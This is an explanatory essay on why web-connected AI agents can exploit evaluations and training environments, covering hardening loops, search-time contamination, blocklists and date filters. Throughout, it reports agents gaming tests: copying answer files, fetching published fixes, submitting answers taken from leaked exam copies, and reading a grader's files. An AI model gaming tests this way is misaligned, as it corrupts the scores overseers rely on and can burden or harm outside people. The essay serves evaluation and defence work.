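# Why open-web access widens the space of agent exploits

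## Closed test environments and what a web connection adds

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task in many steps, sometimes thousands, using tools such as a search engine, a browser or a command line. It can change its plan based on what it finds. Companies now sell agents that edit software, handle customer accounts and write research reports. Buyers want to know how good these agents are before relying on them, so developers and outside evaluators run them on large sets of tasks and publish the scores. Developers also train agents on similar tasks. A program scores each attempt, and training makes whatever behavior earned a high score more likely.

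Both uses depend on the score measuring what it appears to measure. Agents regularly find shortcuts that let them score well without doing the work, and testers have become fairly good at blocking these when the test runs on a sealed computer. An agent connected to the public internet has many more shortcuts available, most of which involve pages and machines the tester doesn't own.

### From prompt to score

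In a hypothetical example, a task designer tests whether an agent can piece together an answer from scattered records by asking how many of the twelve lighthouses on a certain coast still had a resident keeper in 1970. She loads 400 scanned staff lists, newspaper cuttings and letters onto a computer, gives the agent a tool for searching them, and saves the correct answer, seven, in a separate file.

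An agent's environment is everything it can observe or act on during the task. Here that includes the documents, the search tool and anything else on the machine. The designer uses a sandbox, which is a computing environment that its builders try to cut off from everything outside it. The agent receives the prompt, searches for "keeper", opens a staff list from 1968, finds that it leaves out two of the lighthouses, searches again, and submits "seven" after forty steps. A grader (a program, a model or a person) then checks whether the agent has done the task. Here the grader is a few lines of code that compare the submission with the saved answer and award one point.

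Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, divide such a run into inputs (the prompt, the tools and any other instructions), execution (the loop of actions and results) and outputs (the submission and its grading). They point out that most benchmarks report only whether the output passed. This is a problem for the lighthouse designer, because an agent that found the answer file at step two and copied the number would earn the same point as one that worked it out. To tell them apart, she has to read the recorded steps of the run, which is called a log audit. The AI developer Anthropic says in its public guide, *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, that its own rule is not to trust a score until somebody has looked closely at the test and read some of the transcripts.

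### The designer's intention settles what counts as an exploit

Copying the number from the answer file is an exploit, or shortcut, which is a way to pass the grader's check without doing what the task's designer intended. Reward hacking is a broader term for scoring well on a measure while failing its purpose. The idea predates today's agents. In *Specification gaming*, Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) described behaviour that satisfies the literal wording of an objective without achieving the intended outcome, and compared it to a student copying a classmate's homework.

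This definition applies whether or not the agent knew it was breaking a rule, and even if there was no written rule. In *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, a 2025 post for the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), Hamin and Edelman similarly define cheating as a model exploiting a gap between what the evaluator wants a task to measure and how the task actually works. In its *Background* to the post, NIST, CAISI's parent agency, treats the model's understanding as a separate issue. It may matter a great deal for trust in the model, but the exploit spoils the measurement either way.

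The same web search can be legitimate in one task and an exploit in another. A programmer who repaired a bug in an old version of a public software library by downloading the newest version and copying the fix would be doing the job well. In SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark built from past bugs in real projects, the evaluator wants to know whether an agent could have repaired the bug before anyone else had, and CAISI counts the same download as cheating. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a technical report on models from the Chinese company Xiaomi, says only that fetching an existing fix bypasses the task "in this setting". In BrowseComp, a benchmark of obscure questions about the open web, searching is the skill being tested.

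The definition is therefore only as precise as the designer's intention, which isn't always precise. If the lighthouse agent found a local historian's article that had already counted the keepers, using it could be research or a shortcut, depending on whether the designer cares how the agent pieces the count together or only about the number. She may not have thought about it. Sometimes the agent's unexpected route is better. Anthropic reports that its model Opus 4.5 found a loophole in an airline's policy during a flight-booking test and reached a better result for the customer than the test's author had foreseen, which the grader marked as a failure. NIST advises evaluators to put clear rules in the task prompt, and to write those rules they at least have to decide what they want.

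Exploits also differ in what the designer has to repair. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) separates cases in which the scoring is flawed from cases in which the scoring is reasonable but the environment leaves a way around the challenge. The designer would have to rewrite the lighthouse grader if it accepted any submission containing the digit 7, including a list of the numbers from one to twelve, and move the answer file if it lay in an open folder. The paper describes the boundary as fuzzy because scoring and environment together make up the task.

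### Hardening as a loop

Environment hardening means finding and removing the exploits in an environment, usually over repeated rounds. In each round, the designer runs some agents and reads what they did. For example, in the first round an agent might open the answer file, so she moves it to another machine. In the second, an agent notices that the search tool still marks the nine documents she used to work out the answer, so she removes the marks. In the third, no exploits turn up, and she stops.

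Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026), in *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*, automated this with three language-model agents. In each round, a hacker gets up to three attempts to pass the grader without solving the task. A fixer then patches the grader against whatever worked, and a solver attempts the task honestly. The team keeps the patch only if an honest solution still passes. The loop ends when the hacker fails or the loop reaches its round limit. Repetition matters because one task can have several unrelated exploits, and blocking one leaves the others open. In a task about setting up a virtual display, agents installed fake software packages, started a dummy process with the right name, or replaced the program that reports screen sizes with a script that printed the expected text.

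The method works, within limits. On KernelBench, where agents write fast code for graphics processors, the loop cut the success rate of attacks based on publicly reported exploits from 62% to 0%. But the patched grader also rejected every honest solution until a further repair brought acceptance back up to 98%. Results were weaker on Terminal-Bench, a more varied set of command-line tasks. Attacks based on known exploits still succeeded 39% of the time, down from 50%, and the share of honest attempts that passed fell from 76% to 65%. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), hardening cut the share of runs with an exploit from 6.5% to 0.8% and barely changed task success (83.2% before, 82.8% after).

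Developers use the same loop before and during training. Xiaomi's team removed leftover files that could reveal solutions, ran a dedicated hacking agent, fixed the flaws it found, and repeated this until the agent could no longer exploit any of the environments. They kept auditing afterwards because a model in training may find shortcuts the hacking agent missed. *IQuest-Q1* (2026) describes blocking rules that its developers wrote based on the hacking they had observed. The hacker in *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026) also attacks again after every accepted repair.

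An environment will eventually run out of exploits if three conditions hold: it starts with a limited number of them, each round removes at least one, and no round adds any.

- Its contents are known. The tester can, at least in principle, go through every file and program the agent might touch. She may still overlook something (CAISI once found that a solution string had slipped into a configuration file its agents could read), but the thing is there to be found.
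- Its contents stay fixed, so that an exploit stays removed and the tenth round tests the same environment as the first.
- The tester controls it. When she finds a leak she can delete the file or move the grader.

Even then, "finished" means only that the current hacker can't find any more exploits. In the KernelBench experiment, the hacker was still finding new ones after fourteen rounds, although the outside attacks had stopped working by the eighth.

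*Avalon-M1* (2026), a report on training groups of cooperating agents, describes agents using the web to find answers that had been removed from their test environment. The developers merged 305 fixes across 114 environments during a single training run. In one set of bug-repair tasks, agents had been reading the published fix in the project's stored version history, so the developers erased the later history. In an audit after that repair, 24 of 66 sessions fetched the code or the fix from GitHub instead. Those sessions scored 0.58 on average, against 0.05 for the rest. The developers could not always block web access, because some tasks have to download software to work. They eventually wrote rules for individual addresses, and found that even a reputable software registry would serve later versions of the project the agent was supposed to repair.

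### The same question on the live web

Xiaomi responded by cutting its coding environments off from the network, which restores the three conditions. A designer who wants to test web research can't do that, because the agent needs web access for the test. Suppose she drops the 400 documents and lets the agent answer the lighthouse question using the live web, meaning the public internet as it stands when the agent runs.

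The answers to a test may already be online. The test's designer published her questions and answers last year for others to use, and copies are now on a dataset site and in two code repositories. An agent that pastes a question into a search engine finds one of these copies. Retrieving material derived from a test while taking it is called search-time contamination. The designer can block the addresses she knows about, but she has no list of the copies other people have made.

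The agent can also reach people and services. It might email the archivist of a lighthouse trust, claim to be a student, and get the count in her reply. The sandbox had no archivist, and the designer can't patch the archivist's behavior or reset her to a clean state before the next run. The exploit spoils the test and also takes up part of a stranger's working day.

Web pages can also change while the test stays the same. If a historian discovers that one keeper moved out in 1969, and the trust corrects its page from seven to six, an agent that reads the page carefully will answer six and fail, while an agent that copies last year's answer file will still pass. Anthropic mentions that research agents in general face this difficulty, because the correct answer shifts as the reference material changes. New exploits can appear the same way, for instance if a blogger publishes a worked solution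 to the lighthouse question the day after the designer finishes her last round of hardening.

Some designers store a snapshot of the pages and run every agent on that, which makes the test somewhat less realistic. The examples show that the three conditions fail on the live web. Showing that no amount of hardening could make up for those failures takes a more formal argument.

### Available, used, harmful

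How many exploits are available to an agent that looks for them, how often agents use them without being told to, and how much harm follows when they do are separate questions that each need their own evidence. Showing that the web offers far more exploits does not establish that agents on the web cheat far more or do far more damage.

Studies often measure either whether exploits are available or how often models use them, but not both. Zhong and colleagues found that 323 of 1,968 command-line tasks (16%) could be exploited, but they had told the models to look for shortcuts, so the figure measures availability. The 6.5% in *Reward Hacking Benchmark* measures how often models used exploits.

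Agents with web access can find far more published answers than they use. When CAISI ran SWE-bench Verified with internet access, practically every task had a published fix, since the benchmark consists of bugs that people have already repaired. Yet Hamin and Edelman report that agents succeeded by looking up newer code in only about 0.1% of the logs. That figure is a lower bound and comes from models released by 2025. CAISI adds that attempts at unintended solutions of all kinds were much more common than successes. In the *Avalon-M1* audit, more than a third of sessions used the same sort of exploit. Those agents were still being trained with rewards for passing, and developers had just closed an easier route. The comparison is rough because the models and tasks differ, but it suggests that the supply of published answers is, by itself, a poor predictor of how often agents will use them.

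The harm an exploit does depends on its target. An agent that copies the lighthouse answer damages only the measurement. In one of CAISI's security tests, GPT-4o was supposed to crash a server by exploiting a particular flaw, but instead it flooded the server with random data until it stopped responding. Because the server was part of the test, the only harm was one misleading pass. The same command aimed at a working server on the internet would be an attack on whoever runs it. Scores don't measure this harm. Kirgis and colleagues give the example of two coding agents that both get a zero for failing a task, one through a small syntax error and the other by deleting an entire branch of the project's code.

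## The argument that exploits on the live web cannot be listed and removed

Hardening ends when nothing is left to find. The case against relying on it for web-connected agents is that the tester can never know she has reached that point, however many rounds she runs. The argument has four premises:

1. Giving an agent more actions, while the task and the grader stay the same, never removes an exploit.
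2. A web connection adds exploits that nobody has listed.
3. Those exploits change over time, because people keep publishing, copying and editing pages.
4. They sit on systems that the tester doesn't own.

If all four are true, removing exploits one by one can improve a web-connected test, but it can't show that the test is clean.

The premise about adding actions is trivial. An agent that could open the lighthouse answer file before it had a browser can still open it afterwards. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) use the same construction to build tests. They add a mock file system with eight commands to text games such as Wordle and keep each game's own scoring. They plant exploits in the files, such as a hidden copy of the solution, and a program flags every use of one. This works because the designers wrote the list of exploits themselves. The premise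 would hold even if the new connection led to an empty server, so the argument depends on the other three premises.

It is hard to prove by example that exploits cannot all be listed, because any exploit a researcher describes can be added to a list. *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (2026) gives an example from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of software changes, in which the agent had to add a data-import feature to the OpenLibrary project. The task came from a public commit (a recorded change to the code), and the task's identifier contained the commit's reference number. Claude Opus 4.8 earned its score by finding and copying the published answer, which broke no explicit rule. A tester could easily block that commit, but would also have to find every copy of it. People also seem to be bad at making such lists on a smaller scale. *One Goal, Many Commands* (2026) found that 69.0–98.6%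 of blocklists meant to stop agents from carrying out a particular operation on a computer, depending on the operation, missed at least one command that performs it.

*On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* (2026) reports that search engines index public bug reports and security notices within hours of their filing, so a blocklist that is complete in the morning can be out of date by the evening. Finding a fix can also take an agent little effort. In one of the paper's cases, the coding agent Claude Code, running with its default settings, had to repair a flaw in the software package xz that let a function consume unlimited input. Its first four actions after reading the bug description were all web fetches, and the last of them opened the official fix. Eleven turns later it submitted a repair that passed both tests, and its closing message cited the page it had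 fetched.

If a tester knows that a page on someone else's server publishes answers, blocking the agent's access to it works as well as deleting it. But the tester cannot search everything on that server or undo what the agent did there.

The argument depends on these problems occurring together, because each has a remedy when it occurs alone. If the exploits were unlisted but didn't change, a tester would eventually find them through repeated rounds. If they kept changing but were on her own machines, she could freeze them. If they were on other people's servers but were known and stable, she could block every address.

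Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, derive a stronger result from five axioms: as an agent gets more tools, the share of its work that an evaluation covers falls toward zero. Their reasoning is that tools interact. Ten tools form 45 pairs and twenty form 190, and each combination can add new ways for work to be good or bad, while evaluation effort grows at most in proportion to the number of tools. The result depends on the axioms, and it applies whether or not any of the tools connect to the internet, so an agent on an offline computer with two hundred programs would have the same problem.

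### What the theory of reward hacking adds

The best-known formal result on the subject has the same generality. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked when a designer can safely optimize an imperfect measure. They compare policies. A policy is a complete rule for behavior that gives the probability of each action in every situation. Each policy has a true value, T, which is how much of what the designer wants it can be expected to deliver, and a proxy value, P, which is the score it can be expected to earn. The proxy is hackable if there are two policies, a and b, for which

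P(a) < P(b) and T(a) > T(b).

A proxy is unhackable if no switch from an option a to an option b raises the score while making the real outcome worse. Ties are allowed, so an unhackable proxy may give equal scores to options whose real outcomes differ, as long as it never scores the worse one higher.

Their example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth one point to the owner. A proxy that gives a point each for the attic and the bedroom but none for the kitchen is safe if the robot simply picks which rooms to clean. A plan that scores lower on this proxy cleans fewer of those two rooms, and the kitchen can make up for only one, so the owner never prefers the lower-scoring plan. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone scores one point and cleaning the other two rooms scores zero, although the owner prefers the two rooms.

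The safe proxy is no longer safe once the robot can act at random. A policy that cleans the attic half the time and otherwise does nothing averages 0.5 on both the proxy and the true reward. A policy that always cleans only the kitchen scores 0 on the proxy and 1 on the true reward. The first policy therefore scores higher on the proxy, even though the owner prefers the second.

Skalse and colleagues prove that this happens in general. Over the set of all stochastic policies (those that may choose actions at random), two reward functions are unhackable only if one is constant, giving every policy the same value, or if they rank all policies identically. The abstract mentions only the constant case, but the theorem includes both. The proof uses the fact that a policy's value is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each situation. If policies are points on a map, each reward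 function is a steady slope across it. Unless the two slopes point in exactly the same direction, one rises while the other falls in some direction, and when the policies fill an area of the map, the agent can always move a little that way. The result also holds for just the policies that score nearly as well as possible, because those fill an area too.

With a finite set of policies the result reverses, and a useful unhackable proxy always exists. One can find it by starting from the true reward function and tilting it gradually until two policies tie, just before they would swap places in the ranking. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects this slightly by requiring that the policies not all lie on a single line, because there a tie between two different points makes all of them equal. Both versions of the theorem guarantee only that such a proxy exists, which gives a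 designer no reason to believe that the grader she wrote is one.

Skalse and colleagues make no assumptions about how the environment responds to actions. Their theorem covers a sandbox with three files as fully as the internet, so it can't show that the web is worse than the sandbox. The theorem arguably fits the web less well, since the proof assumes a finite number of situations and an environment whose rules stay the same.

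The theorem supports restricting what agents do. Skalse and colleagues conclude that designers must prevent reward hacking by limiting the set of possible policies or the amount of optimization, and they also suggest methods that don't optimize a reward at all. But an agent confined to one folder still has infinitely many stochastic policies, so the theorem still applies. Taking away web access removes some ways the agent can go wrong, but it doesn't provide the guarantee that comes with a finite set of policies.

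The definition is also very strict, because it counts a proxy as hackable if some brilliant policy would score badly on it, even if no agent would ever find that policy. Skalse and colleagues give the example of an agent solving climate change while learning to wash dishes, and write that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking". Laidlaw and colleagues proposed a looser definition in 2024, which *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) restates. Under it, a reasonable proxy is hackable only if the policy that maximizes it does worse on the true objective than some reference policy the designer already had. Whether a web connection makes a grader hackable in this sense depends on what agents find and do on the web.

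### How small leaks add up over many searches

Suppose the tester has blocked every leak she knows about, and each page or set of search results the agent retrieves has a 0.05% chance (one in 2,000) of exposing an answer she missed. This rate is invented for illustration; measured rates come from experiments that block sources. If p is the chance per retrieval and the retrievals are independent, the chance of at least one exposure in n retrievals is 1 − (1 − p)^n.

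| Retrievals in a run | p = 0.05% | p = 0.005% (blocklist removes 90% of leaks) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.5% | 0.05% |
| 100 | 4.9% | 0.5% |
| 1,000 | 39% | 4.9% |
| 10,000 | 99% | 39% |

Leaks that hardly matter in a short run become a serious problem in a long one. The right-hand column repeats the left-hand one a row lower, so making ten times as many retrievals cancels out the benefit of a blocklist that removes 90% of leaks. To bring the risk for a run of 10,000 retrievals back down to 4.9%, the tester would have to remove 99% of leaks. Developers keep building agents that work for longer, so the blocklist has to improve at the same pace to keep the risk from rising.

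These figures are chances of exposure, and the effect on a score can be much smaller. On a benchmark of 100 tasks with 100 retrievals each, the agent would be exposed to an answer in about five tasks. Even if it copied every answer and would otherwise have failed all five tasks, its score would rise by about five points.

Real searches aren't independent, which can greatly change the overall chance of exposure. An agent often rephrases a query and gets the same pages back. If its 1,000 retrievals are 50 different ones, each repeated twenty times, the chance of exposure is 2.5% instead of 39%. Leaks also cluster by task. Suppose that 1% of tasks have a published answer, which each retrieval has a 5% chance of finding, and the other 99% have none. The average chance per retrieval is still 0.05%, but the overall chance of exposure cannot exceed 1%, no matter how long the agents search. More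 generally, if each of 1,000 retrievals has a 0.05% chance of exposing an answer, the overall chance could be anywhere from 0.05%, if they all succeed or fail together, to 50%, if no two ever succeed in the same run.

This kind of dependence mostly makes the simple formula too pessimistic, but agents also learn from what they read, which has the opposite effect. A page that names the benchmark gives the agent a much better search term, which sharply raises the chance of exposure on every later query. For benchmarks built from past bugs, the chance may be high from the start. *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* puts the real fix at most one web query away, because the bug description usually contains an identifier or function name that leads to it.

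An agent that remembers an exploit can use it again in later tasks. Roth and colleagues had three models play ten games of Wordle in a row with a hidden solution file available. The models often needed several games to find the file, but a model that had used it once almost always used it again. If a web agent with lasting memory found a complete answer set, it might also keep using it, and that single exposure would then spoil many results.

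Removing 90% of leaks does not necessarily lower p by 90%, because when a tester blocks the top search result, the next copy takes its place. The *Avalon-M1* agents similarly turned to GitHub once the developers had erased the local copies. Blocking works best when an answer exists in only one place.

### Closed sandboxes can't be fully listed either

One objection is that a command line already lets an agent write and run any program. Nobody can list everything an agent might do with that, even on a sealed machine, so the web would seem to add nothing new in principle.

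*BenchShield* (Zheng, Di and colleagues, 2026) provides good evidence for the first half of this argument. The researchers started from more than 31,000 public agent runs on Terminal-Bench 3, SkillsBench and ClawsBench, which uses mock services. They chose 456 runs with complete enough records to study, and three annotators reviewed each one independently. Of these, 314 (69%) contained reward hacking, in 419 episodes. The researchers selected the runs and included some in which people had deliberately elicited exploits, so the 69% is not an estimate of how often agents cheat. The collection is more useful for studying how exploits work.

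The team then checked how many of the exploits a tester could have predicted from the task files alone. Their software traces the routes by which hidden information could reach the agent, or the agent's influence could reach the score. Over five pooled attempts, it recovered the complete chain of weaknesses for 77% of the exploits on Terminal-Bench 3, 88% on SkillsBench and 100% on ClawsBench, whose twelve tasks are all variants of one environment. On Terminal-Bench 3, it identified the specific channel the agent had used only 43% of the time. The annotators also could not fit 43% of the conditions that triggered exploits into any of their categories, although about half of those cases were attempts based on a weakness the grader didn't have. About a fifth shared a pattern the categories had missed, in which the grader loads the agent's submitted file in a way that runs code hidden inside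 it.

The objection is right that closed environments contain exploits that a careful list will miss, but a tester can often remove them without listing them. Zheng and colleagues estimate that, for four of their seven types of weakness, running the grader in a separate environment would alone remove the exploit routes from 82–95% of the affected tasks. The benefit is lasting and extends to exploits that nobody has noticed yet.

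*Reward Hacking Benchmark* provides similar evidence and reports how often models used exploits. It tested 13 models, each on 40 separate task instances and 35 chains of linked tasks, in a sandbox with a command line and no network. The share of runs with an exploit ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. In one run, OpenAI's o3 had to extract certain identifiers from a large log file, which takes about eight steps. It took two steps by listing the folder, finding an index file that belonged to the grader, and copying the answers. Four general hardening measures, including a grader outside the sandbox and tighter limits on which files the agent could open, greatly reduced exploits, and none of them required a catalog of individual tricks.

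These rates are lower bounds because the detection rules catch only the kinds of exploit their author anticipated. The models tested are also no longer the newest. Kunvar Thaman, who built the benchmark, expects hardening to bring diminishing returns as models get better at finding subtle exploits. He also notes that a sandbox without a network leaves out leakage from the web.

Moving the grader does not stop an agent from finding a published answer. In one task in the BenchShield collection, agents had to work out which records in a telecom company's messy files belonged to the same customer. One agent wrote a program to do this from the files. Another found the task's public repository, downloaded the hidden answers and converted them into the required format. The grader was properly isolated and working correctly, but it gave both agents full marks because it checked only the finished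 file, which did not show where the answers came from.

One result from the same study supports the objection. Cutting off network access alone would have removed the exploit routes from only 2% of the affected tasks, because nearly all the exploits in the collection were local. For tasks like these, the web caused far fewer problems than badly placed files and weak graders. This result probably doesn't generalize to tasks that consist mainly of searching, but a tester with limited time and a command-line benchmark should fix the grader first.

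### An allowlist needs no list of exploits

A tester who uses an allowlist, which names the only addresses her agent may reach, doesn't have to know about any exploit in advance. If a blog post with a worked solution appears tomorrow, the agent can't reach it by default. This reply to the argument succeeds because the premises rule out only showing that no exploits remain by finding and removing them. An allowlist is a different method, closer to the restriction on policies that Skalse and colleagues recommend.

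It still leaves several routes open. A permitted site can host the answer, like the software registry in *Avalon-M1*. The answer may also be in the model already, where network rules can't block it. *Permission Denied* (2026) reports on a task that required the agent to download a dataset and count its tokens, the small chunks that language models divide text into. The access rules blocked the download. The log shows no successful retrieval and no counting, yet the model submitted 79586, the exact count, and passed. It may have memorized the number during training, although the log isn't proof of that.

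Allowlists also get harder to use as the task gets more open. Ten sites are enough for an agent that repairs one software package, but an agent that has to research any question a customer might ask needs thousands. The tester has to check each site for answers and check it again when its pages change, and so is back to searching other people's websites for exploits.

Restricting web access can also make a test less accurate, because a restricted web is a simplified model of the real one. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* proves that, when the set of policies is large enough, at least one pair of policies will rank in opposite orders in two environments that respond differently to the same actions. The exceptions are when all the rankings are the same in both environments or when all policies have equal value in one of them. The agent that does better in the restricted test could therefore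 do worse on the open web. The theorem doesn't show how common these reversals are, so it's a reason to compare the two settings, but not to abandon allowlists.

### The web also adds honest routes

The premises are about how many exploits are available. An agent with a browser can also read documentation, check facts and find tools that make the real task easier, so it might take fewer shortcuts.

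Two studies support the idea that difficulty drives exploitation. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* includes harder versions of its tasks, with more data, tighter limits and more decoys, but the same exploits available. On these versions, the typical number of steps in a successful honest solution rose from 12 to 23, and exploit rates rose for all 13 models. The rate for o3 went from 11.8% to 19.6%. The two Claude models that had never used an exploit on the standard tasks reached 1.8% and 1.2%, though each increase is too small to be conclusive on its own. When Roth and colleagues made Wordle and two other puzzles harder, most of the five models they tested used the planted exploits more. If difficulty does drive exploitation, making honest work easier could well reduce it.

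Some developers give up legitimate sources of help to avoid leaked answers. In *Yet Even Less Is Even Better For Agentic, Reasoning, and Coding LLMs* (2026), the developers turned off web retrieval while testing coding agents. They knew that some bug reports link to pages and images an honest programmer would want to see, but they judged leaked answers to be the greater risk. They also blocked the commands that display a project's version history.

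So the objection is right that web access need not raise the rate of exploitation. The effect depends on whether access makes the shortcut or the intended work easier by a larger margin, and neither of the difficulty studies gave its agents web access. An agent may need only one search to find the shortcut for a task built from a published bug, but if nobody has answered a question online, there may be no shortcut to find, and a browser could only help with the work.

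Agents can also come across answers by accident. In a sandbox, an agent usually has to look for the grader's files, but a search engine can show a published answer to an agent that is only doing its task. Honest research on the web consists largely of retrieving more pages, and each retrieval is another chance of exposure, so the share of spoiled results could rise even as deliberate cheating becomes rarer.

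## Experiments that block sources to measure copied answers

To measure how often agents copy published answers and how much that raises their scores, researchers give agents a published test and web access. They note the questions on which an agent found a copy of the test, block the source, and run those questions again.

They need the second run because the agent might have answered correctly without the copy. Suppose the lighthouse designer writes 1,000 questions and finds that an agent retrieved a leaked answer to 30 of them and got 24 of those right. She blocks the leak and runs the 30 again, and this time the agent gets 18 right. The leak gained it six answers, or 0.6 points on the whole test, although it had seen 3% of the answers. In general:

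gain in score = share of questions exposed × (accuracy with the leak − accuracy without it, on the same questions)

In *Search-Time Data Contamination*, Han, Mankikar and colleagues (2025) introduced the term search-time contamination for this kind of leak. It differs from the older problem of test answers ending up in a model's training data. *Benchmark Contamination* (2026), which classifies both, notes that search-time contamination depends on what the agent does during the test. A tester can therefore change it by changing what the agent can access.

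### Blocking Hugging Face

Han and colleagues at the data company Scale AI tested three search agents from Perplexity: Sonar Pro, Sonar Reasoning Pro and Sonar Deep Research. They chose Perplexity because its interface lets a tester block sites, permit only certain sites and filter pages by date. They gave the agents three tests that people also use for models without web access. Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) has 2,500 expert-written questions from over a hundred fields, and SimpleQA has 4,326 short factual questions. GPQA has 448 graduate-level science questions, which each agent answered four times.

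To find leaks, the team logged every source the agents retrieved. A program flagged a question if a retrieved source's address contained both the name of Hugging Face, a site where researchers share datasets and models, and a short form of the test's name. It flagged about 3.4% of HLE questions for all three agents, 1.0–1.2% of SimpleQA questions and 1.9–4.2% of GPQA runs.

This check misses copies on sites other than Hugging Face, and copies on Hugging Face under another name. It could also flag an unrelated page, because its short form for HLE is "hle", which occurs in "athlete". Some logs clearly show copying, though. Sonar Deep Research worked out its own answer to one question, compared it with the answer in an uploaded copy of the exam, and submitted the uploaded one.

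The designers of HLE and GPQA had already tried to prevent this by restricting who could download the questions from Hugging Face. People downloaded them anyway and uploaded copies that anyone could open. Some uploaders had also removed the canary string, a marker that helps developers keep a test out of training data. Han and colleagues asked for several HLE copies to be removed or restricted. This is the same find-and-remove work as hardening, but it requires someone else's agreement.

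When the team blocked Hugging Face and reran the flagged questions, accuracy on them fell by about 15 percentage points. On the roughly 80 flagged HLE questions, that would be about a dozen answers. The accuracy gap between flagged and unflagged HLE questions was similar, at over 10 points for Sonar Pro and 20 for Sonar Deep Research.

If leaks raise accuracy by 15–20 points on 3.4% of questions, they add about 0.5–0.7 points to the whole HLE score. This effect is small, since an agent that scores around 20% on 2,500 questions has a standard error of about 0.8 points from the choice of questions alone. Han and colleagues argue that small differences can decide which model counts as the best, citing OpenAI's o3, which beat its o4-mini by only 2.2% on HLE. But 0.7 points is less than a third of that gap, so leaks of this size could only reorder models that are already very close. However, the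 estimate covers only one website and agents from mid-2025.

Exposure also depended on the search tool. The team also tried agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, which almost never retrieved a Hugging Face link. The researchers suspect that several of these agents' search tools couldn't read the site's dataset previews. If so, a routine improvement to a search tool could raise the leak rate without any change in the model or the test.

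### Why GPQA showed so little

On GPQA, the agents did no better on flagged runs than on the others, and sometimes did worse. One reason is that they hardly needed the web. Their scores were nearly the same with unrestricted search as with no search, so they could usually have worked out a leaked answer themselves.

Comparing flagged questions with the rest may also hide an effect. Agents may search longer when a question is hard, and a longer search is more likely to turn up a copy. The flagged questions would then be harder than average, and a leak that helped might only raise accuracy on them to the level of the rest. Running the same questions twice avoids this problem. When Han and colleagues did that, they found an effect for Sonar Deep Research on GPQA that had not shown up in the comparison between groups.

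On SimpleQA, Sonar Pro and Sonar Reasoning Pro answered every flagged question correctly, about 7 points better than on the unflagged ones. But the difference isn't statistically significant, because both models also did well on the unflagged questions and few questions were flagged (52 and 48).

### Five search conditions

The team also ran all three tests under five conditions, to see how much of the benefit of searching could come from copying:

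- Default: the agent could search the whole web.
- No Search: it had no sources at all.
- Blocked HF: it could search everything except Hugging Face.
- Only HF: it could search nothing except Hugging Face.
- Date Cutoff: it could search only pages dated before the test's release.

With the whole web available, Sonar Deep Research scored roughly three times as high on HLE as it did without search, and more than twice as high on SimpleQA. Blocking Hugging Face removed only a small part of that gain.

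The rest of the gain may also come from copying, because papers, blogs and mirror sites reproduce test questions too, and they remained open when Hugging Face was blocked. The drop from Default to Blocked HF is therefore roughly a lower limit on what the agents gained by copying, and the drop from Default to No Search is an upper limit. For Sonar Deep Research on HLE, those limits are very far apart. Narrowing the gap requires a control that removes every copy of the test questions and leaves all other pages available.

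### Date filters

A date filter could control for copied answers, since a page written before a test existed can't contain answers copied from it. Under Date Cutoff, scores on HLE and SimpleQA were lower than with the whole web (Default) but well above those without search. If the filter worked perfectly, the difference from Default would be the contribution of newer pages, including copies and discussions of the test.

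Perplexity's filter relies on the dates stored with each page, though, and may miss pages without dates. It also removes legitimate pages that are newer than the test. The drop could therefore overstate or understate the amount of copying.

Researchers who test forecasting models depend on date filters even more, because they ask a model about past events and restrict its search to pages from before the question opened. In *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026) tested this restriction on 393 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. They collected about 100 pages per question through Google's date filter and had a language model rate each page for information from after the question opened. For 71% of the questions, at least one page gave strong evidence about the outcome, and for 41%, at least one page stated the outcome.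 DuckDuckGo's filter did worse, at 81% and 55%.

One question, with a cutoff in November 2021, asked whether North Korea would launch another intercontinental missile before 2024. Google returned a missile database first published in 2017, whose owners kept adding launches through 2023. It also returned a harmless article from 2016 next to a box of related stories, one of which reported a launch in December 2023. Checking the dates printed on pages wouldn't have been enough either, because a page retrieved for another question gave 2020 as its last update but mentioned that Finland had joined NATO in 2023.

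To see whether this affected forecasts, El Lahib and colleagues used the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not). Lower is better, and answering 50% every time earns 0.25. On 93 yes-or-no questions from 2025, the model scored 0.244 without search, about the same with leak-free pages (0.242), and 0.108 with strongly leaking ones. The team chose these questions because each had a page that stated the outcome, so the result estimates the effect of leaks where they exist.

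Search rankings can leak later information even when the pages themselves have never changed. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) gives the example of a search for "October 7" restricted to pages from before 2022. The top results featured conflict in the Middle East, although the date became associated with it only in 2023. In *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026), date-filtered search raised the accuracy of three models by 0.3 to 4.9 points, but it also multiplied the paper's measure of leaked claims by 2.5 to 4.7.

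The problem is probably milder for exam questions. News pages keep gaining facts about wars and elections, but an old chemistry page is unlikely to gain the answer to an HLE question. Recent cutoffs also leak less. El Lahib and colleagues found information from after the cutoff in 46% of Google's pages for questions from 2021 and in 27% for questions from 2025. They recommend stronger safeguards or stored, time-stamped copies of pages.

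### Blocklists

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 prints the full 27-entry blocklist for HLE. Some entries cover an entire site, such as Hugging Face or a homework-help service. Others cover a single Hacker News discussion, one post on X and a few blog articles, which suggests that somebody added them after finding answers there.

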